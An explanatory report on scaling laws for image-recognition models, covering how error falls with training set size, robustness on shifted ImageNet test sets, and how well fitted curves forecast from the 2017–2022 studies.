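# Scaling laws for vision models: how training set size affects accuracy and robustness

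## What is measured: accuracy, robustness and their change with data

Scaling laws for vision models are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate an image-recognition model's error rate to the computing power, model size or amount of data used to train it. People who assemble datasets care mostly about how error changes with the number of training images. They want to know how much a model improves when the dataset grows tenfold, and whether it also gets better at unfamiliar images, such as drawings when it was trained on photographs, or a chair lying on its side in a kitchen.

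Labelled images are expensive, so it is useful to forecast how much a model would gain from more of them. More than 25,000 workers annotated the 14 million images in ImageNet, the best-known labelled collection, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's web page introducing its image model of the same name. Before paying for another collection of that size, a developer would want to know whether it would cut errors by half or by a fifth, and whether the gain would hold on images from other sources.

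### Counting the data

Training set size is the number of distinct examples a model learns from, while samples seen is the number of examples it processes during training, counting repeats. The usual ImageNet training set has 1.28 million images, so a model that goes through it ten times processes 12.8 million samples. A model that goes once through 12.8 million different images processes the same number of samples with roughly the same amount of computation, but its training set is ten times larger.

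Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts. They include the number of epochs (full passes through the data), the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's weights), the batch size (how many images go into one update) and the warm-up length (how long the learning rate takes to climb to its full value at the start of training). The best settings for a million images may be poor for a hundred million, so two teams can get different scaling curves from the same images if one retunes at every dataset size and the other keeps the settings from its first run.

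### The power law

The standard formula for error against training set size is

E(D) = a·D^(−b) + c

Here D is the training set size and E(D) is the error, meaning the share of test images that a model trained on D images gets wrong. The constant c is the irreducible error, which the curve approaches as D grows but never goes below. The constant a sets the height of the curve above c, and its value depends on the unit of D. If D is in millions, a is the error above c at one million images. The scaling exponent b sets how fast error falls as D grows.

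When c = 0, the formula is a pure power law, so every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by 10^(−b). This factor is 0.50 for b = 0.3, which halves the error, and 0.79 for b = 0.1, which cuts it by about a fifth. The table shows how quickly this difference compounds for three invented models that start at 40% error.

| Training images | b = 0.3, no floor | b = 0.1, no floor | b = 0.3, floor at 10% |
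|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 million | 20.0% | 31.8% | 25.0% |
| 100 million | 10.0% | 25.2% | 17.5% |
| 1 billion | 5.0% | 20.0% | 13.8% |

At b = 0.1 it takes a thousand times the data to do what ten times does at b = 0.3.

Taking logarithms of the pure power law gives log E = log a − b·log D. On log-log axes this is a straight line with slope −b, so people read exponents off such plots. A floor bends the line, so in the last column the first tenfold increase in data removes 37% of the error, the second 30% and the third 21%, although b is 0.3 throughout.

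This makes extrapolation risky. Someone who measured only the last two points of that column would see error fall by about a fifth, and could reasonably conclude that b was 0.1 and that there was no floor. Both curves fit those two points, but at a trillion images the curve with a floor gives an error of 10.5% and the curve without one gives 6.9%. Telling them apart requires measurements over a wide range of training set sizes.

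Test error probably has a floor, partly because some test labels are wrong. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) includes a benchmark that re-annotates the ImageNet test images, correcting some of the original labels and allowing several labels per picture. Where the original label is wrong, a model that names the object correctly is still marked wrong, no matter how many images it was trained on.

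### ImageNet and its shifted versions

Most of the curves and comparisons use ImageNet as the reference test set, against which other test sets are judged. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition, begun in 2010, that made it a benchmark. The usual test set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. It is strictly the "validation set", but most researchers both develop and test on it, and the literature uses the two terms loosely. A model's absolute accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly on a given test set, and its error is the share it gets wrong.

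Researchers measure a model's robustness to unfamiliar images on a second test set, which has the same classes but images from a different process. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls the change a natural distribution shift if all the images are unmodified, and a synthetic one if existing images have been altered, for instance by adding noise or blur. Studies often use the same five natural shifts of ImageNet.

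ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of the robustness test sets. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could. They again took photographs from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions. Although the 10,000 new images should have been no harder than the old ones, models typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on them, and the best fell from 83% to 72%. The drop probably occurred because the new images were slightly harder, since keeping only the easiest candidates restored the original scores almost exactly. How much of the drop is real is still debatable. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that correcting for statistical biases in how the new set was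 built reduces it to 3.6%.

ImageNet-R, built by Hendrycks and colleagues, changes the images much more. It has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos and toys. The original ImageNet annotators were told to accept only photographs, so the ImageNet training set contains few such pictures. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, misclassifies 7.9% of the ordinary images of these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

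ImageNet-Sketch contains 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, collected them by searching Google Images for "sketch of" plus the class name, then removed irrelevant results by hand. If a class had fewer than 50 sketches left, they added flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet, a network from 2012, classifies 12% of the sketches correctly, while Recht and colleagues measured its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images at 56.5%. ImageNet-R includes many of the same line drawings, so results on the two sets are not independent evidence.

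*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tests models on photographs of household objects. Paid participants posed the objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and camera viewpoint chosen at random. The dataset contains 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. Performance dropped by 40 to 45% compared with other benchmarks, even though the objects are mostly centred and in plain view.

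ImageNet-A differs in that its makers picked images that are hard for models. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded labelled pictures from the web, removed those that ResNet-50 models classified correctly, and chose clear images by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 pictures and kept 80. The finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, and people classify about 90% of them correctly.

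ImageNet-A was built by filtering out images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while among stronger models each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A steep rise in ImageNet-A accuracy therefore partly reflects the choice of ResNet-50 as the filter.

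Three of the five sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes. Choosing among 200 labels is easier than choosing among 1,000, so the comparison is fair only if reference accuracy is measured on the same classes.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

A conventional classifier learns from images labelled from a fixed list, and can answer only from that list. CLIP learns from images with captions, which are abundant on the web. It turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, and training pushes the two lists together when the caption belongs to the image and apart when it doesn't. In OpenAI's training task, the model had to pick an image's true caption out of 32,768 text snippets. After training, the model can classify images from class names alone. To sort dogs from cats, one checks whether "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" fits the picture better. The score on such a test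 is called zero-shot accuracy, meaning accuracy on a task for which the model received no labelled training examples. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images. It does worse on some other tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits, where it reached 88% accuracy compared with 99.75% for humans. CLIP is convenient for research on data because researchers can replace its training images with ones from a different data source (the place and procedure a dataset came from) and still run the same tests.

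### Effective robustness

If a model scores 80% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNet-V2, its accuracy drops by 11 points. Humans do about equally well on the two sets, so *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) argues that a model ideally should too.

The raw drop is a poor yardstick, though, because it shrinks by itself as models improve. Recht and colleagues summarised their ImageNet results with a straight line:

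accuracy on V2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2%

The line gives 46.4% for a model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a drop of 13.6 points, and 68.6% for a model with 80% accuracy, a drop of 11.4 points. The second model looks more robust, but its smaller drop follows entirely from its higher ImageNet accuracy.

Taori and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each model with what its reference accuracy would lead one to expect. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

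ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the reference test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the baseline, a function that turns a reference accuracy into a predicted shifted accuracy. The baseline comes from a linear trend fitted to ordinary models, usually ones trained on ImageNet with no special measures for robustness. This works only because such models do fall close to a line, which is an experimental finding and could have turned out otherwise. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

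In an invented example that uses the line above as the baseline, model P scores 70% on ImageNet and 61% on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts 57.5% on ImageNet-V2, so P has an effective robustness of +3.5 points. Model Q scores 80% and 68%, and the line predicts 68.6%, so its effective robustness is −0.6 points. Q is the better choice for sorting photographs, since it gets seven more right in every hundred on ImageNet-V2, but P is more useful for studying what makes a model stay accurate on new images and how its training differed.

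High effective robustness alone is therefore not a good reason to prefer a model, because a change in training can raise it while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues found something close to this with video frames, where the shifted test scores a model on whichever of several nearly identical frames it handles worst. Networks trained to withstand tiny deliberate pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such test, but among ResNet-50 models, that training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

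Effective robustness can fall when accuracy on ImageNet rises. When OpenAI fitted a classifier to ImageNet's labels on top of CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other test sets did not improve. Effective robustness fell because the higher ImageNet accuracy predicted higher accuracy on the other test sets too.

### The probit scale

The straight line for ImageNet-V2 can't hold at every accuracy level, because it predicts −9% for a model with 10% accuracy on ImageNet. Its prediction is already too low for one older method at the low end of the real data, which scored 35.1% on ImageNet and 24.1% on ImageNet-V2, where the line gives 18.8%.

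The usual remedy is to stretch the axes. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) plots accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value that has a share p of the standard normal distribution below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64. Going from 90% to 95% therefore covers more distance than going from 50% to 60%, which seems fair because it halves the remaining errors. The scale has no ends, so a line fitted on it never gives an accuracy below 0% or above 100%.

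Probit axes also give a better fit. A line drawn on them through just two of the models that Recht and colleagues tested, AlexNet and the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy, predicts about 25% for that older method, close to the 24.1% it got. The choice of axes makes little difference in the middle of the range, where the probit line gives 57.5% for P and 68.7% for Q, nearly the same as before.

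Effective robustness on this scale is a model's actual accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy the line predicts. To find the prediction, one converts the reference accuracy to a probit, reads the predicted probit off the line and converts it back to a percentage. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) fits its baselines on probit axes. Other papers use the logit, ln(x) − ln(1 − x), which stretches the scale in a similar way but has a simpler formula. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) uses the logit and averages accuracy over several shifted sets before fitting the line, so its figures are not interchangeable with those for ImageNet-V2 alone.

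The choice of reference test set also matters, especially for models that were not trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) plots ImageNet-V2 accuracy against accuracy on ImageNet and, separately, against accuracy on images from YFCC, a large Flickr collection. Most work on CLIP uses ImageNet as the reference, at least partly because so many baseline models exist for it.

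### What more data can change

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) uses the term data efficiency for how much performance changes with more samples from the same source. This is separate from effective robustness.

If a tenfold larger training set halves a model's ImageNet error from 40% to 20%, as in the first column of the table, and the model stays on the straight line for ImageNet-V2, its accuracy on the new images rises from 46.4% to 68.6%. In practice the model has become much better at unfamiliar pictures, but its effective robustness is still zero because it is still on the line. Miller and colleagues found that more data from the same distribution often moves models along the line without raising them above it.

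The exponents differ too. Error on ImageNet-V2 falls from 53.6% to 31.4%, which corresponds to b = 0.23 over that step, against 0.3 on ImageNet itself. The model stays exactly where the baseline predicts as the data grows, so it is not becoming less robust, although the two error curves alone might suggest that it is.

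## 2017 to 2022: the first curves of error against training set size

All the exponents so far in this report came from invented examples. In 2017, two industrial laboratories measured how much image models gain from more data. One used subsets of ImageNet, and the other used a private collection more than two hundred times as large. They described their results with different formulas.

### Slices of ImageNet

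In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested whether error falls regularly enough as training sets grow to plan purchases of data and hardware. The Baidu team used roughly 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, speech and images. For images, they trained ResNets on random subsets of ImageNet, ranging from one image per class (0.08% of the data) to 800 images per class (62%).

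For each training set size, they searched for the network that did best on held-out images, because a network that suits a few thousand images is too small for 800,000. They varied the width of the networks and varied the depth from 10 to 200 layers, which gave between 89,000 and 121 million parameters (the weights that training adjusts). The curve joins the best result at each size. With ten times the images, the best network had about 3.7 times the parameters.

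Hestness and colleagues divide such a curve into three regions:

- In the small data region, the model does no better than guessing. On ImageNet this lasted until about 25 images per class, with an error near 99.9%.
- In the power-law region, the curve is a pure power law.
- In the irreducible error region, the curve flattens towards its floor. The team saw this region only in toy problems and never reached it in a real application.

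In the middle region, the scaling exponent b was 0.309 for ordinary classification error, so ten times the images roughly halved the error. For top-5 error, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's five best guesses, the exponent was 0.488, and ten times the images cut the error by two thirds. The exponent therefore depends on how strictly answers are scored, even when the task and training images are the same. Scaling was slower for language models that predict the next word, where b was only about 0.066 and ten times the text reduced the loss by just 14%. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the team measured none that high for ordinary classification error.

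The power-law region on ImageNet runs from about 25,000 to 800,000 images, which is only about a 32-fold range. An error floor of a few per cent would be hard to see over that range.

The translation experiments give another reason to be careful with the value of b, which varied on the same task mostly because of what the team held constant and which formula they fitted. When they kept the network's size fixed and fitted a power law with a floor, they got exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 for two sizes. When they let the network grow with the data and fitted a curve without a floor, the exponent was 0.128.

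Their most quoted claim is that a better architecture lowers the curve without changing its slope. Two quite different word-prediction networks had exponents within about 1% of each other, and so did two speech recognizers. If this holds generally, a developer can compare designs on a small dataset and trust that the more accurate one will also be more accurate on a large dataset. For images, however, the team tested only ResNets, so the claim about images rests on an analogy with text and speech.

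### Three hundred million images

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used a much larger dataset, JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million web images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm labeled the images using web signals, links between pages and user feedback, and about 20% of the labels are wrong. For example, the algorithm confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses.

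The team trained a ResNet with 101 layers on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images, and on the full set. They then adapted each network to object detection (drawing boxes around objects) and to semantic segmentation (assigning each pixel to a class). On both tasks the score rose logarithmically, by about the same number of points for each tenfold increase in data:

score = p + q·log₁₀(D)

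For classification they made only one comparison. A network trained on ImageNet alone classified 77.5% of the ImageNet test images correctly, and one first trained on JFT-300M classified 79.2% correctly. The 300 million additional images reduced errors by less than 8%. The survey *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) lists a 2018 project on Instagram photos as another case of logarithmic growth.

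Hestness and colleagues found the logarithmic conclusion curious because their own curves were power laws. The two formulas differ in the long run, since a logarithmic line eventually predicts scores above 100%, but they are nearly impossible to tell apart over the range that Sun and colleagues covered. Suppose error follows a power law with b = 0.1 and is 40% with 10 million images. It then falls to 35.8% at 30 million, 31.8% at 100 million and 28.5% at 300 million. A logarithmic line through the first and last points misses the middle two by less than half a percentage point, so four points are weak evidence for either formula.

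Sun and colleagues' comparison also confounds dataset size with the amount of training. They trained on every subset for four epochs, so the network with 10 million images processed 40 million samples and the one with 300 million processed 1.2 billion. On the full dataset, longer training alone raised the detection score from 35.0 at 1.3 epochs to 36.8 at 4 epochs. Part of the gain they credit to more images must therefore come from more training.

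Other choices probably made the gain smaller than it could have been. The full schedule was about ten epochs, but four took two months on 50 GPUs. The settings were based on experience with a million images, and the researchers expected that better ones existed. The gain also depended on network size. Moving from ImageNet to JFT-300M added 1.87 points of detection score for a 50-layer ResNet and 3 points for a 152-layer one.

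Two checks support the result. More than a tenth of the ImageNet test images had near-copies in JFT-300M, but removing them changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The gain also didn't depend on the large number of categories. With 30 million images, the detection score was 31.2 using 941 labels and 31.9 using all 18,000.

### One formula for data and model size

A curve against data alone doesn't tell a developer whether to buy more images or train a bigger network. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, measured both at once. They trained ResNet-50 at seven widths, from 25.5 million parameters down to about 6,000, on seven ImageNet subsets, from the full set down to about 20,000 images. They did the same with five smaller image datasets and three text collections. The core of their law is

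S(D, M) = A·D^(−α) + B·M^(−β) + c

where D is the training set size as before and M is the number of parameters. The first term is error that more data would remove, the second is error that a larger model would remove, and c is what remains when both are unlimited.

If M is fixed, the last two terms together set a minimum error, which is higher for smaller models. Someone who trains a small network on more images will see the curve flatten, and may conclude that the error has reached the task's irreducible level even though a larger network would do better. The same formula gives the largest dataset worth collecting for a given model, which grows in proportion to M^(β/α).

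The sum S goes to infinity as D or M shrinks to zero, whereas real error stops at the level of guessing. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore wrapped it in a second formula, which they write with complex numbers but which amounts to

E = E₀ · S / √(S² + η²)

E₀ is the error of random guessing, 99.9% on ImageNet, and η sets where the transition happens. If S is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the model guesses. If S is much smaller, E is proportional to S. This form was chosen for convenience and is not claimed to be the true law.

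They tested it on ImageNet by using only networks with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters and subsets with at most an eighth of the images to predict the error of all the larger combinations. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5% of the true error, or about 1.4 percentage points for a true error of 30%.

Unlike Hestness and colleagues, they kept all hyperparameters fixed across the grid. Their law therefore describes the error from one training recipe at each size, which may be higher than the lowest achievable error.

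### Vision transformers and the doubly saturating law

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) was the largest of these studies. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them with the same kind of network that language models use for words. The Google team trained models with 5 million to nearly 2 billion parameters on JFT-3B, a successor to JFT-300M with almost 3 billion images, and on subsets of 30 million, 300 million and 1 billion images. Training a model took from less than one day on a single core of a Google TPU chip to more than 10,000 core-days.

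"Scaling Vision Transformers" mostly reports 10-shot error. To measure it, the researchers trained each network on JFT, froze it, fitted a linear classifier on its outputs using ten labelled ImageNet images per class, and tested the classifier on the usual ImageNet test set. They also fine-tuned the networks by continuing to train every weight on all of ImageNet. The largest network reached 90.45% accuracy this way.

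Their curve has computing power on the horizontal axis. For each budget they took the lowest error that any combination of model size, dataset size and training length achieved. Over more than two factors of ten in compute, these best results fell on a straight line on log-log axes, but the line bent at both ends. They describe the whole curve with

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

where C is compute. The constants a, b and c do the same work as in the standard formula, and the largest models were beginning to approach the floor c.

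The new constant, d, flattens the curve at low compute. A pure power law gives an infinite error at zero compute, but even a model that always predicts the most common class gets some images right. Adding d to C keeps the error finite, at a·d^(−b) + c when C is zero. Extra compute changes the error very little when C is much smaller than d, and d has almost no effect when C is much larger. The table shows both effects for the invented constants a = 0.357, b = 0.35, c = 10% and d = 0.1.

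| Compute C | Pure power law, aC^(−b) | Doubly saturating law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 179% | 87.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 11.4% |

The results for separate dataset sizes show how much a developer gains from ten times the images, which the law's exponent does not, because the law is about compute. The next table gives the lowest 10-shot error on ImageNet that four of the models reached on each subset, at any training length Zhai and colleagues tried.

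| Parameters | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million | 48.4% | 48.1% | 47.8% | 47.9% |
| 22 million | 33.5% | 32.5% | 32.6% | 32.4% |
| 86 million | 28.6% | 23.7% | 23.3% | 23.2% |
| 303 million | 27.8% | 20.5% | 19.0% | 18.5% |

The smallest model gains half a point from a hundred times as many images. It has too little capacity to learn much more from them, so the model term of Rosenfeld and colleagues makes up nearly all of its remaining avoidable error. The largest model in the table gains over nine points, but even its curve is far from straight on log-log axes, with b = 0.13 for the first tenfold increase in images and 0.04 for the second. Both slopes are much flatter than the 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues found, but their networks grew with the data and were trained on ImageNet itself.

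Larger models also needed fewer images to reach the same error. The model with 5.5 million parameters had to see nearly 100 times as many images as the one with 303 million to match its 10-shot error, and about 20 times as many to match its error after fine-tuning. With more computing power, it was therefore best to enlarge the model too. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues at Google later trained a model about twelve times the size of the largest from 2021 (*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, 2023).

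The training records also show the effect of training set size separately from the number of samples seen. After about 250 million samples, the model with 303 million parameters had gone through the 30-million-image subset eight times when trained on that subset, and through less than a tenth of the 3-billion-image set when trained on that set. Its 10-shot accuracy was 66.0% with the subset and 66.9% with the larger set. After 16 billion samples, the figures were 67.2% and 81.5%. Accuracy with the subset had peaked at 72.2% after about 55 passes, then fallen as the model overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training images that do not help with new ones. The number of distinct images therefore matters much more in a long training run than in a short one.

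The datasets differed in more than size. When Zhai and colleagues trained models on JFT-3B instead of JFT-300M for the same length of time, ImageNet accuracy rose by about one percentage point for small and large models alike. The gain appeared before the models trained on JFT-300M had begun to repeat images, so overfitting can't explain it. The newer dataset was probably of higher quality. A curve that moves from an older dataset to a newer, larger one therefore combines the effects of size and quality.

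All of these networks learned from noisy labels. Zhai and colleagues also compared their largest model with networks that learn from images without labels, such as SimCLR v2, BYOL and DINO. They point out that the comparison was loose, because those networks had trained on images close to the target task rather than on a web-scale collection. Curves for models trained on captions appeared from 2022 on.

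Zhai and colleagues found that a strong penalty on large weights in the network's last layer made a model worse at predicting JFT labels but better at 10-shot ImageNet classification. This complicates forecasts, and a developer who checks only the score on the training task could pick the wrong model.

### Good fits and bad forecasts

Researchers usually estimate a scaling exponent by fitting a formula to all the measurements and reporting the best-fitting value. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) showed that this value can forecast poorly. They trained a vision transformer on JFT-300M, fitted the power law with a floor to its 10-shot error up to 500 million samples, and checked the forecasts between 1 and 2 billion. The best-fitting exponent was 0.24, but an exponent of 0.40 gave the best forecasts, even though the two curves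 were almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting.

As in the invented example earlier, a floor can make a steep curve look shallow. On log-log axes, the standard formula has the slope

−b·(1 − c/E)

where E is the current error. A curve with b = 0.24 and no floor has a slope of −0.24. So does a curve with b = 0.40 whose floor is 40% of the current error, since 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24. Suppose the current error is 30%. With a hundred times the data, the curve without a floor predicts 9.9% and the other one 14.9%. The steeper exponent gives the more pessimistic forecast. The measurements can separate the two only through a slight bend, which noise easily hides.

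Points from the early part of training make it worse, because there the error has not yet settled into a power law. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues simulated this with a simple classifier whose true floor they knew, because they had flipped 20% of the labels themselves. The standard formula recovered the right behaviour only after they threw out all the early points. They proposed a more flexible one:

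(E − c) / (E₀ − E)^α = βx^(−b)

Here x is the number of samples seen, E₀ is the error of random guessing, and α controls how slowly the curve leaves the guessing level. When α = 0, the new formula reduces to the standard one. They compared the new formula with three older ones on 72 image tasks, one for each combination of six networks, four test datasets and three numbers of labelled examples per class. The new formula gave the best forecast, or tied for the best, on more than 70% of the tasks.

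Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, went further and let the slope itself change. With a single change of slope, or break, their formula is

E = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

The letters have different meanings in this formula, where a is the floor and c₀ is the first exponent. Well below x = d₁, the large bracket is close to 1, so the curve above the floor is a power law with exponent c₀. Well above d₁, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f₁ sets how sharp the bend is, and each further break adds another bracket with three more constants. The formula can also describe error that rises for a while before falling again, which the older formulas cannot.

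The broken power law gave the best forecast on 50 of the same 72 tasks, the formula of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues on 10, and the three older formulas on 12 combined. The table shows the held-out errors for 10-shot ImageNet classification. Each figure is the typical gap between forecast and measurement, as an approximate percentage of the measured error.

| Network | Power law, no floor | Power law with floor | Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Broken power law |
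|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 61 million parameters | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| ResNet, 494 million | 12.7% | 12.7% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Vision transformer, 32 million | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Vision transformer, 110 million | 4.6% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| MLP-Mixer, 73 million | 9.3% | 9.3% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| MLP-Mixer, 226 million | 9.8% | 9.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

An MLP-Mixer is a third type of image network, simpler than a transformer. The first two columns agree in every row, presumably because the best fit put the floor at zero. The early data showed no sign of a floor, so allowing for one did not improve the forecast.

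These errors are small, but the test was fairly easy. In the benchmark that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues built, researchers fit the formula to the first half of each curve and use it to predict the second half, so they extrapolate only by a factor of two. A company deciding whether to collect ten times as many images needs a longer forecast. Caballero and colleagues show some accurate forecasts over more than a factor of ten, but a break far beyond the last measurement leaves almost no trace in the data, so no formula fitted to that data can predict it reliably.

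The broken power law also forecast poorly on some tasks. On Caltech101, a small dataset of everyday objects, its forecasts for the smaller MLP-Mixer with 25 labelled examples per class were off by about 19%, compared with 8% for the plain power law. Extra constants improve forecasts when a curve is smooth and well measured, but can make them worse when it is noisy.

The horizontal axis in the benchmark is the number of samples seen, including repeats, although Caballero and colleagues describe the curves as showing the effect of training set size. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues justify this by noting that repeated images work like new ones until accuracy peaks, which matches the training records from 2021. This no longer holds after the peak, so the curves don't show what happens when a developer runs out of new images.

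### Does architecture change the slope?

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also compared exponents across networks, and their result is hard to reconcile with the 2017 claim that architecture only shifts the curve. Within each of the three families, the larger network had a larger exponent on ImageNet, meaning a steeper curve. In language modelling, however, larger models had slightly smaller exponents.

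The two results may not conflict. Hestness and colleagues chose a new network size for each dataset, so none of their curves belonged to a single model size. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues kept each network fixed and followed it through training. The later experiments do rule out the simplest reading of the 2017 claim, that a small network and a large one improve by the same proportion with the same extra training.

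A model's shape seems to matter less than its size. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) varied three dimensions of vision transformers trained on JFT-3B: depth, width, and the size of the hidden layers inside each block. The fitted data exponent stayed at about 0.65, give or take 0.06, whichever dimension varied. This exponent can't be compared directly with the 2017 value, which is half as large, because the two come from different formulas and different measures of error.

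In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) built a network whose internal features rearrange in a fixed, known way when the input image turns by 90 degrees. The network therefore does not have to learn separately what a sideways aeroplane looks like. The researchers compared it with ConvNeXt, the ordinary network it is based on, using nine small datasets with between 3,300 and 262,000 training images.

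When both networks trained from scratch, the new design won on all nine, by 10.3 percentage points on average and with a sixth of the parameters. Its lead was largest on small datasets. The fitted line was

lead in points = 52.74 − 9.72·log₁₀(D)

so the lead shrinks by 9.72 points for each tenfold increase in training images and reaches zero at about 267,000. The built-in knowledge about rotation does the work of additional data, and it is worth less when data is plentiful. Oddly, it did not help most where orientation is meaningless. The lead was 27.9 points on photographs of aircraft, which are nearly always upright, and 1.9 points on microscope images of tissue, which have no right way up.

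Each of the nine points on that line is a different dataset, however, so the trend may reflect differences between the tasks rather than dataset size. The aircraft set is small but also requires fine distinctions between similar planes, while the tissue set is the largest and has only two classes. Training both networks on increasingly large subsets of a single dataset, as Hestness and colleagues did with ImageNet, would settle whether size explains the trend.

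A lead can also shrink when the exponents are equal. If two networks have errors of 60% and 48% with 10,000 training images, and both have b = 0.3, ten times as many images reduces the errors to about 30% and 24%. The lead falls from 12 points to 6. Only a crossing, where the ordinary network overtakes the other, would show that the exponents differ.

When Hölzl and colleagues trained both networks on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on the nine datasets, the ordinary network scored 2.8 points higher on average. The largest gap was on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, where the rotation-aware network scored 75.7% when trained from scratch but only 62.5% when pre-trained and fine-tuned. The fine-tuning recipe evidently did not suit that dataset, but the ordinary network still leads by 2.3 points on average across the other eight. This is some evidence that built-in rotation awareness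 no longer helps once a network has trained on 1.28 million extra images.

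## 2019 to 2021: more data moves models along a line

Most of the curves from 2017 to 2022 track error on ordinary test images, so they don't show how much of each gain carries over to images from other sources. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tested hundreds of models on pairs of test sets, one ordinary and one from a different source. They found that accuracy on the ordinary set usually predicts accuracy on the other very closely, and that adding more training images of the same kind doesn't change this relationship.

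### Rebuilding the test sets

Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 to check whether some of the apparent progress on ImageNet was specific to its test images, which researchers had used to develop models for almost a decade. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. They drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and two of the researchers labelled them under the original instructions.

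If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have gained little on the new pictures. In fact they lost the least. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method that predates deep networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. A straight line summarises the results:

accuracy on new pictures = 1.69 × accuracy on original pictures − 72.7%

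For a 110-layer ResNet that scored 93.5% on the original pictures, the line predicts 85.3% on the new ones, and the network scored 85.2%. The ImageNet line, which has a slope of 1.11, is about as accurate, predicting 66.7% for a 152-layer ResNet that scored 67.0%. The ranking of the models also barely changed.

Both slopes are above 1, so each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with more than a point on the new ones. Progress specific to the old images would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Recht and colleagues note that their data can't rule out inflation of the old scores by the same amount for every model. Sampling error is also a poor explanation for the gap between old and new scores, since with 10,000 images it is at most about one point in each direction.

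To measure the effect of slightly harder images, the team built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs. They chose each photograph based on the share of crowd workers who had selected it as an example of its class.

| How the team chose photographs | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
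| Same mix of shares as the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Every share at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest shares in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All the photographs were correctly labelled, but average accuracy varied by 14 points depending on the version. On each version, the models still fell close to a straight line. The details of data cleaning therefore greatly changed the line's position but hardly changed which models did better.

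Human accuracy falls less than model accuracy on the new photographs. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had five trained people label images from both test sets. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on ImageNet and 11% higher on ImageNet-V2.
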